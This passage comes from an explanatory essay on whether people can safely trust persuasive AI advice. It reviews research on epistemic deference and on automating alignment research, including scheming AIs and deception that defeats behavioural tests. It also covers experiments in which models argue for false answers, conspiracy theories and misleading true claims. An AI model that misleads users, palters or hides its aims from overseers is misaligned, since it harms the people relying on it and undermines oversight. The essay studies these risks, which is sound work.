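Maynard builds on the work of the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and colleagues, who hold that people check what others tell them for reasons to doubt it, and provisionally accept it if nothing arouses suspicion. An AI could then win acceptance without deceiving anyone, just by lacking the hesitation, evasiveness and obvious self-interest that make people suspicious. Some of the psychology is well supported. Maynard cites experiments in which easily processed statements seemed truer even to people who knew facts that contradicted them. The application to AI is still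 a hypothesis, as Maynard says, and nobody has tested it directly.

His explanation also relies heavily on signals requiring effort or risk, but a signal can be informative without either. People can rely on a thermometer because its readings rise and fall with the temperature. Similarly, a chatbot's hesitation would be useful if it expressed doubt mainly when it was likely to be wrong. The familiar cues therefore fail because of how current systems behave, and better training could make some of them work again.

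### Are people hard to fool?

Hugo Mercier, another cognitive scientist, defends a much more favourable view of human judgement in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). As Maynard summarises the evidence, most attempts at mass persuasion fail, including most propaganda, advertising and religious campaigns. People are sceptical of new claims, especially those that conflict with what they already believe or come from an unfamiliar source. If Mercier is right, an unreliable AI should have trouble convincing people, as the dilemma's missing premise requires.

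The historical record is good evidence that people are not generally gullible, but it is weaker evidence about how they respond to chatbots. Propaganda is unsolicited and gives everyone the same message, whereas a chatbot answers the question a person chose to ask. That person often has no firm opinion on the matter, so the answer does not conflict with an existing belief. After several months of useful answers, the chatbot is also no longer an unfamiliar source.

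Being hard to persuade is also different from being good at telling true claims from false ones. In the earlier formula, a stubborn person has a low switch rate when the AI is wrong, but may have an equally low one when it is right. Consulting an adviser, good or bad, then makes little difference to how often that person is right. Mercier's case would fully rescue the dilemma only if people resisted the AI's mistakes more than its correct claims.

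People do adapt, however. Maynard points out that they learned to distrust advertising during the twentieth century. He expects people to stay more alert when they have been warned, when the stakes are high, when they know the subject, when they compare several sources, or when they have repeatedly seen the AI make mistakes. For the man asking about his calf, the stakes are high, but perhaps none of the other conditions apply. Maynard also speculates that sophisticated users could be more vulnerable, since they use AI more and may be too sure that they would notice a problem, but he says the extra practice could equally make them better at judging it.

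### Persuasion by facts and reasons

Stafford, whose essay defends the missing premise, offers a different reply to the undercutting argument. He thinks AI persuades people the way they ought to be persuaded. In the experiments he discusses, models were most persuasive when they offered facts and evidence. Psychological techniques such as moral reframing worked less well, and tailoring the message to the individual added little. He argues that models therefore have no secret method, and that anyone persuaded by one side will probably hear from the other.

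*Change my view*, a paper on the dynamics of persuasion, traces the ideal of dialectical persuasion back to Aristotle's *Topics*. According to this ideal, people who share evidence and reason together should converge on the correct view. Philosophers contrast dialectical persuasion with rhetorical persuasion. If chatbots persuade dialectically, it is hard to see why anyone should object.

But the ideal assumes that the evidence is shared. A chatbot may make a dozen claims that the person has never heard and cannot check during the conversation. False claims look the same as true ones, and a list of true claims can mislead by what it omits. Stafford himself reports that the more persuasive models tended to be less accurate, and he compares this to bullshit in the philosophical sense, speech made without regard for whether it is true. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*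 found that models could hold coherent, persuasive debates but could not show that they understood the deeper structure of the dialogue. So a successful exchange of reasons is not good evidence that the AI understood them.

Stafford answers that people will eventually stop trusting models that mislead them. If he is right, the models' true arguments will also lose their influence, unless people can tell which ones are true. This is very close to the loss that *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* describes. Distrust would protect people from false beliefs but make it harder for anyone to change their minds with a good argument. Experts might suffer most, since research advances partly because they can recognise when a strange new idea is right.

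Even if a persuasive AI says only true things, whoever controls it can choose which arguments people hear. *Believe Me* warns that persuasive AI could shift power, depending on who controls it. For example, a company's chatbot could make only true statements about pensions but always give the case for the company's own funds first and at greatest length. A fact-checker would find nothing to correct. Stafford argues that persuaders have to work with the facts, but this does not protect the customers, because the company can choose which facts to use.

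### When greater accuracy justifies deferring

The dilemma also assumes that a trustworthy AI is safe to follow. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, examines a strong version of this idea, which he calls AI preemptionism. On this view, if an AI is a recognised authority on a subject, its answer should replace the user's own reasons rather than be weighed alongside them.

The argument for this view rests on track records. If a person is right 70% of the time and an AI 90%, then someone who cannot tell when the AI is wrong does best by always following it. Sometimes preferring their own opinion lowers their accuracy towards 70%. Experts also lose accuracy this way. In most of the clinical studies described earlier, clinicians who overruled the AI were usually wrong.

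Lange rejects preemptionism because he thinks the usual objections to deferring are even stronger for AI. People may assume that an accurate AI has already taken account of everything they know. An AI that influences what they read can also make its mistakes harder to discover. AI lacks the hesitation and self-doubt that sometimes show that a human expert may be wrong, and it may give no reasons to replace those the user is supposed to set aside.

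He proposes that users treat the AI's answer as one strong reason among others. In practice they defer by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

- the question lies outside the field in which the AI has been shown to work;
- there is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making errors;
- a human or AI authority of similar reliability disagrees;
- the user has relevant information that the AI plausibly did not consider.

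The last condition clearly applies when a patient remembers that he never mentioned his flight. Each condition is a way to lower the switch rate for wrong answers without lowering it for right ones. Lange's rule is therefore better than always trusting or always suspecting a source, provided that people can tell when the conditions apply.

A persuasive AI can interfere with this judgement. If the man mentions the flight, the chatbot may assure him that it makes no difference. If he finds a doctor who disagrees, the chatbot can argue that the doctor is being overcautious. The rule protects him best when the evidence comes from a source other than the chatbot, such as a published error rate or a clinic's policy of scanning everyone with his symptoms.

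Lange's account of authority compares the adviser with the person asking, so an AI as good as a human doctor could count as an authority for a layperson but would not automatically count as one for another doctor. His standard is demanding, and he expects few current systems to meet it. Narrow medical imaging systems that have been through rigorous clinical trials come closest, partly because clinicians have a way to question odd results. Lange therefore requires some way to find errors, even where human-level accuracy is enough to make deferring reasonable.

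### Reliable and still easily wrong

In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) grants that generative AI, which produces text and images, is generally reliable, but denies that this is enough to make it trustworthy. In his view, people should trust a source only if it is *safe*, meaning that it could not easily have been wrong.

One of his examples is a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it very nearly fail on every jump. It is statistically reliable, but nobody should trust it. In another example, someone who reasons from the long odds that a lottery ticket has lost will almost certainly be right, but doesn't *know* that it has lost, because a few balls could easily have fallen differently. Reading the result in a respected newspaper does give knowledge, because the newspaper takes care to print the correct numbers.

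Pritchard thinks AI resembles the parachute and the guess about the lottery. A human expert who makes an honest mistake was at least trying to be accurate. But when a model invents a source, he argues, it shows an indifference to truth that could easily produce another false answer, in ways that are hard to predict. He concludes that people can never gain knowledge by trusting AI alone, though they can gain it with AI's help if they check what it tells them.

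He also rules out trusting generative AI in the way people trust one another. Someone who trusts an informant expects the informant to believe what they say. Pritchard borrows the example of a creationist schoolteacher who teaches evolution well but privately thinks it is false. Her pupils can rely on her lessons, but they would feel betrayed if they found out what she believes. Pritchard argues that generative AI has no beliefs about what it presents, so it cannot be trustworthy in this sense. He admits that some researchers disagree about whether it understands anything.

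Pritchard's case for a sharp difference between AI and people has weaknesses. Concern for the truth does not guarantee safety, since even a well-meaning doctor might easily have missed a clot at the end of a long shift. Pritchard also relies on the observation that models usually retract a false statement as soon as someone challenges it. But when the consultants in the Harvard study mentioned earlier challenged the AI, it responded with more attempts to persuade them. A model that retracts statements as soon as it is challenged may also retract true ones.

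People can also usually act sensibly without knowledge if they have probabilities and some idea of the consequences. For example, it would be foolish to plan one's retirement around a lottery ticket, even without knowing that it will lose. If the only alternative to a fairly reliable chatbot is guessing, Pritchard's argument is no reason to guess. The argument does count against the dilemma in another way, because it describes how an AI could match a human expert's error rate and still be worse to trust without checking. For Pritchard, "as good as a human expert" would have to mean that the AI's answers could not go wrong more easily than the expert's, and an average score does not measure that.

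### Questions nobody can readily check

A patient can usually find out whether he had a clot, but nobody can look up whether a plan to make future AI safe will work or whether an ethical theory is correct. People have little besides arguments to go on for questions like these, so they could easily be misled if convincing arguments stop being evidence for their conclusions.

Many AI companies plan to have AI do much of their safety research, including alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. A common objection is that people want help with this work because they do not know how to do it, so an AI trained on their grades may learn to repeat their mistakes in a form that looks good to them.

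Clymer (2025), in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, proposes that developers get round this problem by grading how an AI arrives at its conclusions, for example whether it changes its view when it should and notices important uncertainties. They would use questions on which the graders have no strong opinions, such as how student loans affect university enrolment, and avoid questions such as whether to legalise guns. They could train several AIs in slightly different ways and consult them as a panel. To test the method, they could leave everything after 2020 out of the training data and check whether the AIs forecast later events well and rediscover major research results.

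The aim is an AI that improves its beliefs as well as the best humans can and reports its findings as faithfully as top human experts. It may flatter people a little, but no more than the researchers it replaces do. Clymer concludes that in this case "the situation is no worse than if humans performed their research instead", which is premise 3 of the dilemma applied to research. He adds the important condition that the AIs must not be secretly pursuing their own goals, and he does not expect training for truth-seeking to guarantee this.

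Readers of the essay objected that the dangerous kind of bad research is subtly wrong and hard to distinguish from good work, and that AIs could come out of training with confused goals. Clymer replied that people have confused goals too, and that human institutions are messy but tend to correct themselves over time. One reader responded that a failing is not harmless just because humans share it. The reader argued that most groups of people set to work on a very hard problem would eventually drift into doing something else.

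Clymer's point about self-correction applies better to people than to AIs working quickly. Human researchers flatter different employers and make different mistakes, and their rivals have years to find the errors. A thousand copies of one model may all flatter the same executive in the same way, and finish before anyone has read the first report. Even if each copy is only as sycophantic as a human expert, the research as a whole can be more biased. "As good as a human expert" would therefore have to describe the whole system of research, including how researchers disagree and check each other's work.

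Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, describes two ways to judge a piece of work. A reader can evaluate the output, for instance by checking the claims in a physics textbook, or evaluate the process behind it, for instance by looking at the authors' reputations and the peer review. Most real judgements combine the two. A detective may believe Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because Bob doesn't seem capable of inventing a story that good. If Bob were superintelligent, the same alibi would prove very little. This is another example of undercutting defeat, which here depends on what the detective knows about Bob.

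The distinction explains why equally good work can deserve different levels of trust. People who read a colleague's research usually have evidence that the colleague was trying to get it right. Carlsmith points out that such evidence may be harder to get for an AI, so readers would have to examine its output more closely to be equally confident. Therefore, an AI whose papers look as good as a top expert's has not yet earned the same trust.

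Researchers can still gather evidence about the process. They can train a model on easy problems and test whether it stays honest on harder ones that they can also check, which gives some indication of how it will behave on problems they cannot check. They can also try to work out its aims by examining its internal workings. A deliberately deceptive AI could make the behavioural tests unreliable, and perhaps some of the internal ones, so Carlsmith regards detecting deception as especially important.

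Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about research that experiments or formal proofs can test. He is less hopeful about what he calls conceptual research, which people judge mostly by thinking about whether an argument is right. His examples include philosophy and predictions about the distant future, fields with a weaker record of reaching agreement. Experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is good, and a standard of "top human expert" is hard to apply when they cannot agree on who meets it. He plans to automate the testable work first and use it to develop better ways of judging the rest.

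Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* discusses when people could hand over almost all of this work, including strategic decisions. The AIs must not be scheming, meaning secretly working against the people who use them. They must try hard at tasks whose results nobody can check, and have good judgement in areas with little feedback. They must also stay this way over the equivalent of decades of human work, during which they may change one another's views.

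Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considers the level of top human experts a reasonable target. The essay's author acknowledges that today's experts disagree strongly about what to do, but guesses that their level of judgement would still be enough, perhaps with several AIs using different approaches. The hope is that a good enough, though imperfect, first generation would improve its own judgement and build better successors. The author is uncertain how easy it is to reach that starting point, and says that a rushed handover would carry huge risks.

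Human-level judgement is only a starting point, because later changes could make an AI's judgement better or worse. An AI with a slightly mistaken idea of good judgement might revise itself to fit that idea. If it was also persuasive, the people supervising it would probably agree that each new version was wiser than the last. Human experts have the same weakness, but they do not redesign their successors every few months, as an AI might.

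A more direct target would be a large truth advantage, meaning that the AI persuades people of true claims much more easily than of false ones. This would address the undercutting argument, because being persuaded of a claim would remain good evidence that it is true. Matching human experts' accuracy would not achieve this, because two advisers can be right equally often even if only one of them is much less convincing when wrong. Matching experts' truth advantage would be better, but people could still accept more false claims in total if the AI persuaded far more people.

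Researchers can measure a truth advantage, meaning that an AI argues more convincingly for truths than for falsehoods, only where they know the answers. They have no answer key for ethics, so they would have to hope that an AI with this advantage in history or medicine also has it in ethics.

A developer might instead ask philosophers to rate an AI's ethical arguments and train it on the ratings. The danger is that the AI would learn to produce arguments that convince philosophers. Some of these would be good, since philosophers are trained to spot mistakes. But an AI that tries thousands of arguments and keeps the best rated will also keep some whose mistakes philosophers tend to miss. Human philosophers want their colleagues' approval too, but the AI could still be worse. A philosopher who publishes a bad argument can usually expect a rival to attack it, while an AI trained on the whole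 profession's approval would have learned to convince the rivals as well.

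## Persuasion experiments: does the truth have an advantage?

Researchers measure a persuader's truth advantage by choosing questions with known answers and telling the persuader which answer to defend. They then compare how many people it persuades when the assigned answer is right and when it is wrong.

### A quiz with paid persuaders

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, ran this test as a ten-question quiz. Each question had two possible answers and was about trivia, an illusion or a forecast. Quiz takers discussed each question in a chat with a persuader, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the AI company Anthropic. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to defend either the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for right answers,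 and human persuaders earned money when a quiz taker chose their assigned answer.

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude defended the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it defended the wrong one. Human persuaders changed accuracy less in both directions, to 78.0% and 62.4%.

True arguments had an advantage over false ones, whether they came from Claude or from people. Out of a hundred answers that quiz takers gave alone, about 30 were wrong and 70 right. Claude's true arguments corrected a net 12 of the 30 wrong answers, or 41%, while its false arguments turned a net 15 of the 70 right answers wrong, or 22%. The false arguments lowered scores by more points than the true ones raised them because quiz takers had more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. For human persuaders the shares were 26% and 11%, so the truth's advantage was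 perhaps slightly larger, in proportion, with people. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also found a smaller truth advantage for AI than for human persuaders, and none when participants saw only a bare hint instead of having a conversation.

The same figures show how reliable each adviser would have to be to help. If Claude defended the right answer on a fraction *a* of the questions, quiz takers would get 82.4*a* + 55.1(1 − *a*) percent right. That is more than the 70.2 percent people got working alone only if *a* is above 0.55. The threshold is 0.50 for the human persuaders. It is 0.68 for DeepSeek v3, which Liu and colleagues tested later on a partly different set of questions, because its false arguments lowered accuracy by 17.5 points and its true ones raised it by only 8.3. These thresholds are rough, and the difference between Claude and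 the human persuaders could be due to chance. All three are below the accuracy of people working alone, so an adviser who knows less than the quiz taker can still help.

Claude lost influence as the quiz went on. On the first question, people agreed with Claude about 13 percentage points more often than with a human persuader, and this lead shrank by about one point per question. The decline came mainly from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer, on which agreement fell by 1.6 points per question. When it argued for the right answer, the decline was small enough to be chance. Agreement with human persuaders didn't decline in either case. Some quiz takers stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, so they had probably noticed that it was misleading them. After that, agreement with Claude dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%. The same experience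 with a human persuader made almost no difference.

This supports Stafford's prediction that people will learn not to trust models that mislead them. But the conditions made learning easy. Claude argued for the wrong answer half the time, the instructions warned that the partner might not be helpful, and people caught Claude misleading them on questions they could answer themselves. If a chatbot is wrong one time in ten, on subjects its user knows little about, the user has far fewer chances to learn.

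Liu and colleagues compared separate groups, so their figures show only net changes. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 participants to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true, both before and after AI advice. This gives the two switch rates in the earlier formula directly. In one part of the study, OpenAI's GPT-4o defended verdicts that were right half the time. When it disagreed with a participant, the participant adopted its verdict in 75% of sessions if the verdict was right and 51% if it was wrong.

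In the datasets of Berger and colleagues, where the AIs gave a verdict without arguing for it, the corresponding rates were 34% and 20%. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but both rates were more than twice as high for the AI that argued, and the ratio between them was no better. In the earlier example of a hundred people with sore calves, switch rates of 0.75 and 0.51 would mean that an adviser who is right 60% of the time lowers accuracy from 0.70 to about 0.685, because the truth advantage, though real, is too small to make up for the adviser's errors.

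### When people are unsure to begin with

Quiz takers could resist many false arguments because they already knew most of the answers. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) instead asked 2,724 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and analysed only those whose confidence in it was between 25% and 75%. GPT-4o then argued for or against the theory in a text chat. The table shows the average change in belief, in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

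| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.8 | −11.2 |

In the first two versions, the truth had no clear advantage on average. The split between true and false is approximate, since a few conspiracy theories turn out to be true, but the theories participants chose included the claim that the 11 September 2001 attacks were an inside job. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, because the standard model promoted the theories just as readily.

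With the safeguards removed, arguments against a theory changed belief by 40 points or more in 16% of people, compared with 8% for arguments in favour, a difference that the averages hide. The misleading AI more often slightly increased people's belief in the theory, whereas the debunking AI was better at getting them to abandon it.

People also rated the misleading AI's arguments as stronger and its manner as more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it than after talking to the debunking AI. Costello and colleagues suggest that this may be because participants already found the theory partly credible, so the debunking AI had to challenge their judgement. This counts against the dilemma's missing premise, because these people trusted AI more after it had just given them poor advice.

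Correcting the false beliefs worked well. The researchers told the misled participants what had happened, and a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 17.7 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But the correction came immediately and addressed exactly the claims that had misled them. If a chatbot wrongly tells a man that his calf is only strained, he will not get a correction like this.

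The instruction to be accurate made GPT-4o less able to persuade people of conspiracy theories, in two ways. In about 15% of conversations, it did not really argue for the theory. Sometimes it began by supporting the theory and then argued against it as it brought in accurate facts, and in these cases belief fell by 14.4 points. When it did argue for the theory, it was about two thirds less effective than the standard version. Debunking stayed about as effective as before, so the instruction created an advantage for the truth.

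The instruction could not stop the model from misleading people with true statements, a practice called paltering. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the conspiracy theory rose by 8 to 13 points, depending on the experiment.

Telling a model to avoid falsehoods helps only with falsehoods it can identify. GPT-4o could evidently tell which claims about chemtrails to drop, but a model that has mistaken a blood clot for a muscle strain will follow the instruction and still give the wrong answer.

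### More persuasion, less accuracy

The conspiracy experiments compared true and false conclusions. Researchers can also vary the AI itself and test whether the more persuasive versions are more accurate, as we would hope if influence followed reliability. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did this in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), with 76,977 adults in the UK who discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models.

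Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between their final average and that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. The researchers used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims from 0 to 100, and counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. The model's scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample that both rated. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate.

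One way to increase persuasion was post-training, the further training a model receives after learning from large amounts of text. The researchers trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. For two open models, whose weights anyone can download, this added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3. The paper's summary gives an increase in persuasiveness of up to 51% from post-training, which probably refers to the smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. Hackenburg and colleagues report that its effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, and that it then matched or beat a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model.

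Giving the model different instructions also made it more persuasive. The most effective of the eight sets of instructions told it to provide facts and evidence. This moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring arguments to the person added less than half a point.

Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions. When told to use information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts.

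Accuracy mostly fell as persuasiveness rose. Under the information prompt, 62% of that model's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 56% and 70% in one experiment and 72% and 82% in another. Choosing replies for their predicted persuasiveness lowered the accuracy of the open models by 2.2 points. Between August 2024 and March 2025, OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o made it 3.5 points more persuasive and 12.5 points less accurate.

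Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive settings would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. That is almost seven inaccurate claims in about ten minutes, compared with about one in the average conversation they studied.

The study does not show that falsehoods persuade better than facts. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but became no more persuasive. After they controlled for the total number of claims, more inaccurate claims were not associated with more persuasion. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body whose staff worked on the study, warns against this misreading in *How do AI models persuade?* and offers another explanation. A model that has to keep producing facts may run out of good ones and turn to weaker material.

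Persuasiveness does not always come at the expense of accuracy. When the researchers trained the open models to imitate earlier successful conversations (supervised fine-tuning), accuracy rose by 4.9 points and persuasiveness did not change significantly. Among open models with the same post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

Political opinions can't be scored as true or false, so these results don't show whether AI persuades people more easily of true conclusions. They do count against the idea that AI is more influential when it is more reliable. Influence and reliability can diverge even if false claims are no more persuasive than true ones. If people respond to the number of claims and can't easily tell which are true, a developer who selects for persuasion will get more claims, but not necessarily more accurate ones. Preference training can have the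 same effect even when the developer isn't aiming at persuasion, because it also selects answers by how people react to them.

### Past the human level

Someone defending the dilemma could accept all this and still say that good human persuaders are just as dangerous, so an AI with an expert's error rate would do no more harm than a persuasive expert. The experiment described in *Believe Me* tested this assumption. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations in which 6,923 people talked to an AI or a human without being told which. The AIs included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

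In three of the four studies, the persuaders tried to change people's opinions on UK policies. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AIs moved opinion about 13 points more than a chat about something unrelated did.

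| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During about eight hours of coaching, debaters practised against the AI, saw which of their earlier conversations had worked, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about 54% more factual claims, but their small improvement in persuasiveness could have been due to chance. No individual debater or member of the public had an estimated persuasiveness reliably higher than the AI's average.

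A fourth study measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with an unrelated chat, canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence.

These results show that human persuaders do not set an upper limit, since the AI had more influence than world-class competitors. Greater accuracy does not explain the AI's lead. Some models made more accurate claims than the human persuaders and others made far less accurate ones, but accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion. People were also bad at noticing inaccuracy, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

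The chatbot's lead in persuasion over ordinary people matters most for the man with the sore calf, because his brother-in-law is one of them. If the results for opinions about policy carry over to his case, a chatbot arguing by text could influence him more than twice as much as his brother-in-law could, while being wrong equally often.

The AI's advantage depended on speed and length. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, whereas debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its factual claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Liu and colleagues had found that Claude's advantage might come partly from words such as "absolutely" and "completely", but the 2026 study did not support that explanation, since its AIs used fewer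 such words than people did and were still more persuasive. A developer who wanted to reduce an AI's influence to the human level could therefore start by making its answers shorter.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone worried that a single chat will decide how people vote next year. The fading matters much less for medical advice, because the man decides that same evening whether to go to the clinic.

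### Instructed persuasion and ordinary advice

In all of these experiments, researchers told the AI which side to take. This lets them compare how people respond to true and false arguments, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary chatbot would be wrong. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, Claude defended wrong answers half the time because they told it to. The experiments can therefore be used to estimate the switch rates, but estimates of the AI's accuracy have to come from other sources.

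The size of the effects may not carry over to everyday use either. The AIs were instructed to persuade, and a chatbot answering a question may argue less forcefully. Participants were also paid, and AISI doubts that many people would choose to sit through long, fact-filled political discussions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues add that their persuaders were strangers, while much real persuasion takes place between people who know each other. People may be more persuasive when talking in person to a relative than in a text chat with a stranger.

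But the experiments could understate how much an AI's advice influences people in everyday use, because participants had not asked for the AI's opinion or received months of useful replies from it.

The false arguments were also unusual because, in most cases, the model was defending a position it would probably have rejected if asked directly. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models are more persuasive when they defend the side they agree with, although their arguments for the opposite side can be more elaborate and of higher quality. If that holds for advice, some of the truth advantage in these experiments may come from models being worse at defending what they would normally call false. A model making an honest mistake would not have this disadvantage, because it would be giving the answer it favours.

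### Two AIs before a judge

The best evidence that persuasive AI can help people reach correct answers comes from experiments in which the persuader has an opponent. In an AI debate, two models defend opposite answers before a judge who usually knows less than they do. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The method depends on it being harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

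*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) provides the best-known support for the idea that the truth has an advantage. Its debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. According to the summary by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. But part of the benefit may have come from debaters quoting the hidden text. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can see the text too.

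Later experiments with human judges also favour debate. In the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues, debate between two opposing AIs raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy fell slightly with a single AI, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate mainly helped people who were already right to stay right. Participants with mainstream views on COVID-19 switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with a single AI, compared with 8.6% of debates.

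Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to argue about little-known scientific and technological developments. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group had more room to improve, since it began below the 50% expected from guessing. Its final accuracy was still low, although combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised it to 65.3%.

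Debate helped AI judges less reliably. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. When panels of identical AI judges discussed a case, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. In mixed panels, they gave up wrong answers more often. So a true position does not always win an argument, even when both sides are equally skilled.

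Elasky and colleagues tested when debate helps. One model solved a coding or logic problem, a second model criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic improved the judgements in three of the five combinations of models. In these, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no real advantage over the judge, which tended to summarise its objections instead of checking them. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule. The benefit came almost entirely from the critic's first statement, so a single independent objection may be nearly as useful as a full debate.

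These experiments show that a lot can depend on whether people hear both sides, as Stafford expects they will. Most people who ask a chatbot for advice hear from only one adviser, which did not improve accuracy in either study with human judges. The man with the sore calf could ask a second chatbot to make the best case for getting a scan. That would probably help him most if the second chatbot raised something he could check himself, such as whether a long flight increases the risk of a clot.

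## Trust experiments: do people notice an unreliable AI?

An unreliable AI would do little harm if people learned to ignore it. Stafford expects them to learn this, and the dilemma holds only if they already have. Most persuasion experiments can't test this, because participants encounter the AI once and never find out how often it is right. Trust experiments vary the AI's track record and measure whether people follow its advice less when that record is bad.

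### Four wrong answers in a row

Jones and colleagues ran four such experiments for *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. One question was which would be smoother, a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size. The questions were hard, and participants got about half right.

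They then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor", OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and answered each one again. The instructions warned that the advisor might not always be correct. On the first four questions, the advisor argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth, it disagreed with every participant. The table shows how often people adopted its answer to that question. Participants with feedback saw the correct answer after every conversation.

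| Experiment | Feedback? | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: participants unsure of their answer | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: participants unsure of their answer | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: participants sure, and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: participants sure, and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |

People learned to follow the good adviser more than the bad one only when they got feedback. The 10-point gap in the last row could be due to chance, so the adviser's record made no detectable difference there.

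Even with feedback, people learned slowly. In the first experiment, 61% adopted the fifth answer of an adviser they had just seen fail four times. These participants were so unsure of their own answers that about 40% would have switched by chance, but chance does not easily explain the rest. Afterwards, they rated the same adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

In the third experiment, the last question was always one that the participant had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. Among participants who had received feedback, 67% believed the AI, because the feedback had shown them that it was reliable. Only 38% of those who had received no feedback believed it. The feedback taught people how reliable the AI was, but not how to recognise its mistakes. Trusting an AI that is nearly always right is sensible, but it makes each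 rare mistake more harmful.

These experiments have limits. The first three used psychology students, with 35 to 61 people in each group, and nobody earned money for right answers. A patient worried about a clot has more reason to think carefully than a student earning course credit. The model was also instructed to argue.

### Noticing errors without acting on them

People without feedback noticed some of the AI's mistakes. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, those who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But people who had four conversations with the bad adviser were no more cautious in the fifth. Jones and colleagues suggest that these people were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

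Participants also couldn't tell why the model was wrong. After four confirmed errors, they thought it about equally likely that the model had made honest mistakes and that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers. The second explanation was correct. A customer who thinks a shop's chatbot made a bad recommendation by mistake may trust its next one, even if the shop designed it to sell the most expensive product.

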